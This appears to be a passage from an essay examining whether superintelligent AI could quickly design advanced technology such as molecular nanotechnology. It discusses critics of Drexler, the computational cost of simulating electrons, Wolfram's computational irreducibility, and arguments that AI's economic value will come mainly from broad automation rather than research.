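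The physicist Richard Jones read *Nanosystems* closely and found no obvious violation of physical law. But in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* he argues that the machines it describes would be much harder to build than their supporters think. At the molecular scale, surfaces stick together strongly and heat constantly shakes every part, and the book leaves many vital components as "black boxes". Phoenix, an advocate of the technology, replies to sceptics in general that they should find a specific error or admit that they don't know. That is fair to ask of anyone who calls the machines impossible, but Jones objects that they would be hard to build, and a design with no known errors can still be impractical. Phoenix's organization once thought a molecular fabricator plausible within a decade, and over twenty years later nobody has one.

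Exploratory engineering doesn't predict when something will be built. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but points out that it is consistent with centuries of steady progress. He guessed in 2013 that people had come 10–30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries left. A reader objected that machine intelligence could speed this up, which seems right if the delay comes from a shortage of ideas. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives the electrical relay as a precedent. Inventors knew its principle in the 1820s, but nobody built computers from relays until much later because there was no good theory of computation.

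In 1981 Drexler proposed designing proteins as the first molecular machines, but protein design proved very difficult. His *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* argues that recent AI models have reopened this route. He still expects a long chain of developments, with several more generations of materials and devices after the first proteins.

### Would the inventions look familiar?

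Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that a superintelligence's inventions would look familiar, and use AlphaZero's chess as evidence. They expect an AGI asked to improve paperclip production to recommend good equipment, cheap metal and large factories near sources of energy. If asked for a fusion plant, they think, it would start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve the design.

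Drexler begins with the limits that physics imposes, as do Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but they disagree about how much room those limits leave. The room for improvement differs between technologies. A perfect solar panel would do the same job with four times the output, while a computer that used a million times less energy could fit into places and do jobs that nobody considers now. Paperclips are an especially favourable example for the familiar view because they are a simple product that people have been refining for over a century.

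For the forecast in their title, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that AGI will do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. The lowest is a 16% chance that computing becomes cheap enough, which relies partly on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so each operation would use at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy from one or two molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. Sending a signal across one junction between nerve cells takes many thousands of these molecules. The estimate therefore looks far too high and the forecast too pessimistic, but the argument about familiar inventions doesn't depend on the estimate or the forecast.

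### When the equations are too hard to solve

The main obstacle to designing things from known laws is the amount of computation required. The blogger titotal gives the example of predicting a material's band gap. An exact description of *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction takes *K*³ᴺ numbers, because it must cover every combination of positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. Even with ten points in each direction, describing those electrons takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

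Physicists use approximations instead. The time for a common fast method grows as *N*³, and for a more accurate one as *N*⁴. For a computer with 128 processor cores, titotal gives these rough times:

| Electrons | Fast method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The fast method of calculating band gaps is often wrong by a factor of two. The more accurate method is still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Even a perfect calculation would describe only an ideal crystal, and real samples contain impurities that someone has to measure. Titotal concludes that a superintelligence could not design something like a molecular factory without many experiments, so it would need time and would make mistakes.

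A problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be solvable. A protein with 100 links, each with three possible positions, has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, yet many proteins fold in milliseconds because they don't pass through every shape. About 280 error-free qubits could hold the state that takes 10⁸⁴ ordinary numbers to describe, so quantum computers might eventually help simulate electrons.

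Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, argues for a more general limit, which he calls computational irreducibility. He thinks that for some systems, nobody can predict the outcome with much less work than following every step. His best-known example, rule 30, repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks random.

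Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that irreducibility means AI can never solve all of science. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a similar system, and it predicted the simple regions well but usually failed on the complicated ones. The network had only about 800,000 parameters, and its failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists. Wolfram notes that its performance sometimes improved suddenly during training and might do so again.

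Wolfram also expects every irreducible system to have "pockets" of regularity that allow shortcuts. AlphaFold seems to have found some in proteins. In a 2020 test its predicted shapes were typically off by about the width of an atom, although calculating such shapes from basic physics had never been practical. Wolfram suspects it partly matches pieces of a protein to those in its training data and partly uses regularities nobody had noticed. It is less accurate for some complicated proteins. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over decades, and no comparable collection exists for molecular factories.

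Engineers have an advantage over biologists because they can choose what to build. A chip designer only needs to find one arrangement of silicon atoms that switches reliably and can be repeated billions of times, not predict how every arrangement would behave. A superintelligence could likewise avoid designs whose behaviour it couldn't calculate. That would rule out some good machines but leave many others.

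### Research or automation

AI may make people richer mainly by doing ordinary work rather than by producing better inventions. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that most of AI's economic value will come this way. They estimate that research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US output per hour since 1988, or roughly 20%, and that about half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment.

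They also compare how output responds to more labour and to more research. They use an elasticity of 0.6 for labour, so doubling it with everything else fixed would raise output by 2^0.6 − 1, or 52%. The elasticity for research is about a fifth as large, so doubling research would add about 9%. Research would also be hard to automate first, because much of it is physical. By their count, just 6 of the 14 main tasks of medical scientists require only abstract reasoning.

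*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies may still automate AI research early because AI researchers are expensive, their work tolerates failed attempts, and few regulations stand in the way. Research on AI, chips and weapons could also matter more for national power than for total output. A commenter adds that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to the economy.

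Another objection is that past figures come from human researchers, who take decades to train and can concentrate for only a few hours a day. A reader raises it in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Erdil and Barnett's article, and Barnett replies that the claim concerns only R&D, not technological progress as a whole. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the labour needed to put inventions to use, all of which broad automation would supply.

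The 20% figure probably understates the contribution of research, because inventions also give companies a reason to buy equipment. In a standard growth model, each percentage point of growth from better technology produces 1/0.6, or about 1.7, points of growth in output per worker once investment catches up. On that basis, research accounts for about 35% of the growth since 1988. That is still less than half, and physics is only a small part of the research it covers.
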